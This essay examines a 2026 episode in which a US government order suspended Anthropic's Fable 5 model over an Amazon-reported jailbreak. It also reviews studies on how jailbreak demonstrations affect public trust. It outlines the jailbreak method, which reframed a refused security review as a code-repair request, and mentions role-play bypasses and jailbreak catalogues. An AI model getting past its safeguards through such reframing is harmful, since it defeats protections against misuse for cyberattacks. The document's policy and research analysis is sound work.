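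Anthropic later wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That doesn't quite match the official's account. Both accounts could be true if the old safeguards were strong in general but failed against one technique, though each side had a reason to give the account it did.

### The private report and the viral post

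Anthropic wrote that the order came after the government learned of the Amazon report, and sources told Axios and Fortune the same. On 16 June the bug bounty firm 0DIN wrongly told its readers that Pliny's viral jailbreak had led to the order. None of the officials the two outlets quoted mentioned Pliny.

The mistake was easy to make because Pliny's screenshots were public and almost nobody had seen Amazon's report. But a video maker who believes a viral post took a flagship model offline will probably conclude that going viral is the way to get a government's attention.

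In this case, officials didn't need a public demonstration. But Fable 5 isn't a fair test of private reporting, because Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, could reach the Treasury secretary within a day. Rich Barton-Cooper told xAI about something that sounds far more dangerous and got an automated reply. Someone without Jassy's contacts might still need to demonstrate a jailbreak publicly before any official would listen.

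The officials were also ready to act. Herrera and Nolan cite the Washington Post, which reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, partly because Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos than officials expected. The administration had already fought the company over military use of its models. A similar jailbreak report about another company's model might have led only to a few phone calls and a quiet fix.

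### How dangerous the Amazon jailbreak was

The government was mostly concerned about the model behind the safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. If Fable 5's safeguards were the only thing preventing the public from using it for Mythos-level hacking, any gap in them was alarming. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, also said he agreed with the administration, according to the law firm Steptoe.

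Officials also disliked Anthropic's response. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said it had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the issue (*They screwed us*, 2026).

Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that Friday, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few simple, already known flaws, and said other public models could find them too. Its later tests of weaker models supported that claim. Anthropic also argued that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, companies would essentially have to stop releasing new models.

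Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's paper because Anthropic asked for her opinion, and she described it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave several models code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when they asked it to repair the code. They then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

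Moussouris did not consider this a bypass. People who defend computer systems routinely find flaws, fix them and check the fixes, and she thought the order had taken away their best tool for this work. Attackers could still use foreign and open-weight models, which US export controls can't restrict.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. According to Moussouris, the colleagues who signed had not read Amazon's paper. Their signatures are good evidence that people in the field value these models, but they don't independently confirm that the jailbreak was harmless.

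In Fortune, Kahn (2026) pointed out a difficulty with Moussouris's view. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for targets. Moussouris's better argument is that attackers could already do this with other models. If so, the technique gave them little extra help, whether or not it counts as a jailbreak.

She had also warned that blocking the technique would make Fable 5 worse for defenders. The new classifier did block it, but also stopped more harmless coding requests. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she replied that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence. Those requests now go to the weaker Opus 4.8, and most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. Neither she nor Anthropic said how many harmless requests the classifier stops, so it is hard to tell whether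 the fix did more harm than the flaw.

### Why a minor bypass looks like a serious one

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block ambiguous requests, such as a request to find security flaws, as well as dangerous ones. The classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

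Some jailbreaks only get a model to answer requests it refuses as a safety margin, and those answers are unlikely to hurt anyone. Others go further and might produce a working attack. The two look identical on video, because in both cases the model refuses, the user tries another way, and the model complies. A cautious company may even look worse, since a wider margin means more refusals of harmless requests for people to get around on camera.

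The officials had the same difficulty. Anthropic wrote that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, which is one reason it began drafting its severity scale. Anthropic's own findings would put the Amazon technique at the bottom of that scale. A universal jailbreak that unlocked the full abilities of Mythos 5 would be near the top, but someone on a hurried phone call could describe both as a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The Schneier on Security blog post *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) was just as brief, stating that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

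A count of working jailbreaks can still mislead an audience. 0DIN ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks against three Anthropic models and found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. A video announcing that 11 old jailbreaks still work on Anthropic's newest model would be accurate but would leave out the improvement. The comparison is also flawed because the suspension cut short the tests on Fable 5, and the totals don't show what each jailbreak produced.

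A severity scale would have helped only if both sides trusted the person doing the scoring. Anthropic chose Moussouris, which gave officials a fair reason to want a second opinion, but Axios reported that they objected because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that if nobody could make the models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might be a change of attitude so that everyone felt "safe, secure and happy". CAISI would have been a better judge than either side's allies. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, but did not say whether it ran them before issuing the order.

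### How audiences respond to warnings and failures

Researchers do not seem to have published any experiments on how jailbreak videos affect viewers. Studies of written warnings about AI, a public talk and reports of AI mistakes give some idea of what to expect.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked 97 Americans to read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The evidence for the first change was overwhelming. For the second, the data were about 37 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they had not. The readers' views on whether developers are responsible for harm hardly changed, and the results were inconclusive on whether their views about humans losing control of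 AI changed.

The finding about safety testing is weaker than it looks because the survey asked different questions on that subject before and after the reading, which may explain some of the change. Hou and colleagues also measured opinions only once after the reading, as soon as people had finished, and a viewer's alarm could fade within a week.

People who know little about AI risk may change their views the most. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk on whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it. Among the 89 who answered both surveys, the median estimate of that risk rose from 50 to 70 percent. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered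 their estimates and none raised them. Those who had heard only a little also gained the most confidence in their answers.

Soares gave the talk, there was no comparison group, and people who attend a lecture on human extinction are not typical. The pattern is still a concern for jailbreak videos because most of their viewers would be newcomers. If newcomers become both more worried and more certain after an hour with a moderator who raises objections, a ten-minute video with no objections could have a similar effect.

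Vivid examples may change feelings more reliably than they change opinions. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two experiments, one on science funding and one on satellite security, in which an AI system helped people imagine how a distant policy problem might affect them personally. Compared with a story written by an expert, the personal version made both problems feel closer by similar amounts, 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Its effect on policy attitudes varied much more, at 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. This may be because people had less settled views about satellites. If so, jailbreaks would be closer to the satellite case, since few people have thought about them.

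Both versions were stories, though, so the experiments don't show whether one filmed failure persuades people more than a failure rate does. A video maker would most like to see that comparison, and it would be cheap to run.

More is known about trust. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people on how they react to mistakes by government AI systems. In one, a nationally representative group of Americans read about either an algorithm or a person who had miscalculated benefit payments. They then rated how likely a different algorithm or person, in another place, was to make such mistakes. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 4.81 for the algorithm and 4.30 for the person. People saw algorithms as much alike, so after reading about one algorithm's errors they expected similar errors from another.

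People who knew more about AI showed the same effect, including technology workers and those who scored well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms. Telling participants that the algorithms had little in common removed it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) summarises other studies with similar results, including one in which a single poor system made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

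Generalising from one model to others is sometimes correct with jailbreaks, because the same technique often works on several companies' models. If Anthropic's tests are right, the administration made the opposite mistake in June 2026 when it treated a behaviour that many models shared as a danger specific to one model, even though Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about all of them.

Viewers may also draw the wrong conclusion about what else a chatbot can't do. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the summary of a study that found people infer too much when AI fails at something humans find easy. Most adults can easily see through a flimsy role-play, so someone who watches a chatbot fail to do so may decide, without good reason, that it is also useless at medicine or arithmetic.

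A single example of a made-up answer can be enough to reduce people's trust in chatbots. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) surveyed people about such answers and showed them one. Some participants hadn't known that chatbots make things up, and they seem to have lost trust when they saw the example. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Losing some trust is probably good for people who had trusted every answer.

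It is uncertain whether any of this affects how people vote. In a survey of 1,099 Americans, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people's trust in AI and the risks they saw in it predicted whether they supported slowing its development or banning some kinds. But people who already want a ban may be more likely to see risks, so the survey can't show that a frightening video would change anyone's vote.

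A better experiment could borrow its method from *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026). In that study, before each video of a robot trying to throw away a water bottle, viewers bet real money on whether it would succeed. Researchers could show people a jailbreak video, a written success rate or neither, then have them bet on whether a named chatbot will refuse a new request. The bets would show whether viewers had become better at predicting failures or just more nervous.

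### False alarm and false reassurance

After a demonstration, people may be alarmed by a failure that was staged or trivial, or they may relax too soon when the company says it has fixed the flaw.

A staged failure can leave viewers with a true belief. Even if someone off camera fired the BB gun in InsideAI's video, viewers who concluded that role-play can get past a chatbot's refusals were right, as tests on other robots have shown. But staging does damage if people later learn of it and stop believing honest demonstrations. Research on deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, gives some reason to expect this. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two experiments suggesting that warning voters about deepfakes can make them distrust political videos in general, including real ones.

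Warnings don't always backfire. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reported that written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting political deepfakes. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which reading a short general warning beforehand helped protect people from a chatbot that was trying to change their minds, without a filmed demonstration of a chatbot misbehaving. This is some evidence against the claim that the public will take AI's weaknesses seriously only after a dramatic demonstration.

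Researchers have studied false reassurance much less. None of these experiments followed people after a company announced a fix. The Fable 5 announcement shows how false reassurance could happen, since "over 99%" makes the problem sound solved. The figure covers only one technique, and even there someone who made 100 independent attempts against a 99 percent block would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. That would matter a great deal with a jailbreak for biological weapons, but it hardly matters with the Amazon technique, because the answers were mild and Anthropic says that whatever still gets through lacks the detail an attacker would need.

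If Anthropic was right about the severity, the alarm in June caused disproportionate disruption. Customers around the world, including defenders, lost access to the model for more than two weeks, and in early July OpenAI was still holding back GPT-5.6 while it talked to the government. But the government could lift the order once it had better evidence. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, and opened a channel for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It might not have taken these steps without the alarm.

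Too much reassurance is harder to notice than too much alarm, and so harder to undo. A business that believes a flaw is gone has no reason to test for it again, and journalists are less likely to cover a partial fix than the failure that led to it. Exaggerated alarm is probably the worse error when a jailbreak is mild, because there was little to fear, but believing too early that the danger has passed is worse when the jailbreak gives real help with a weapon.
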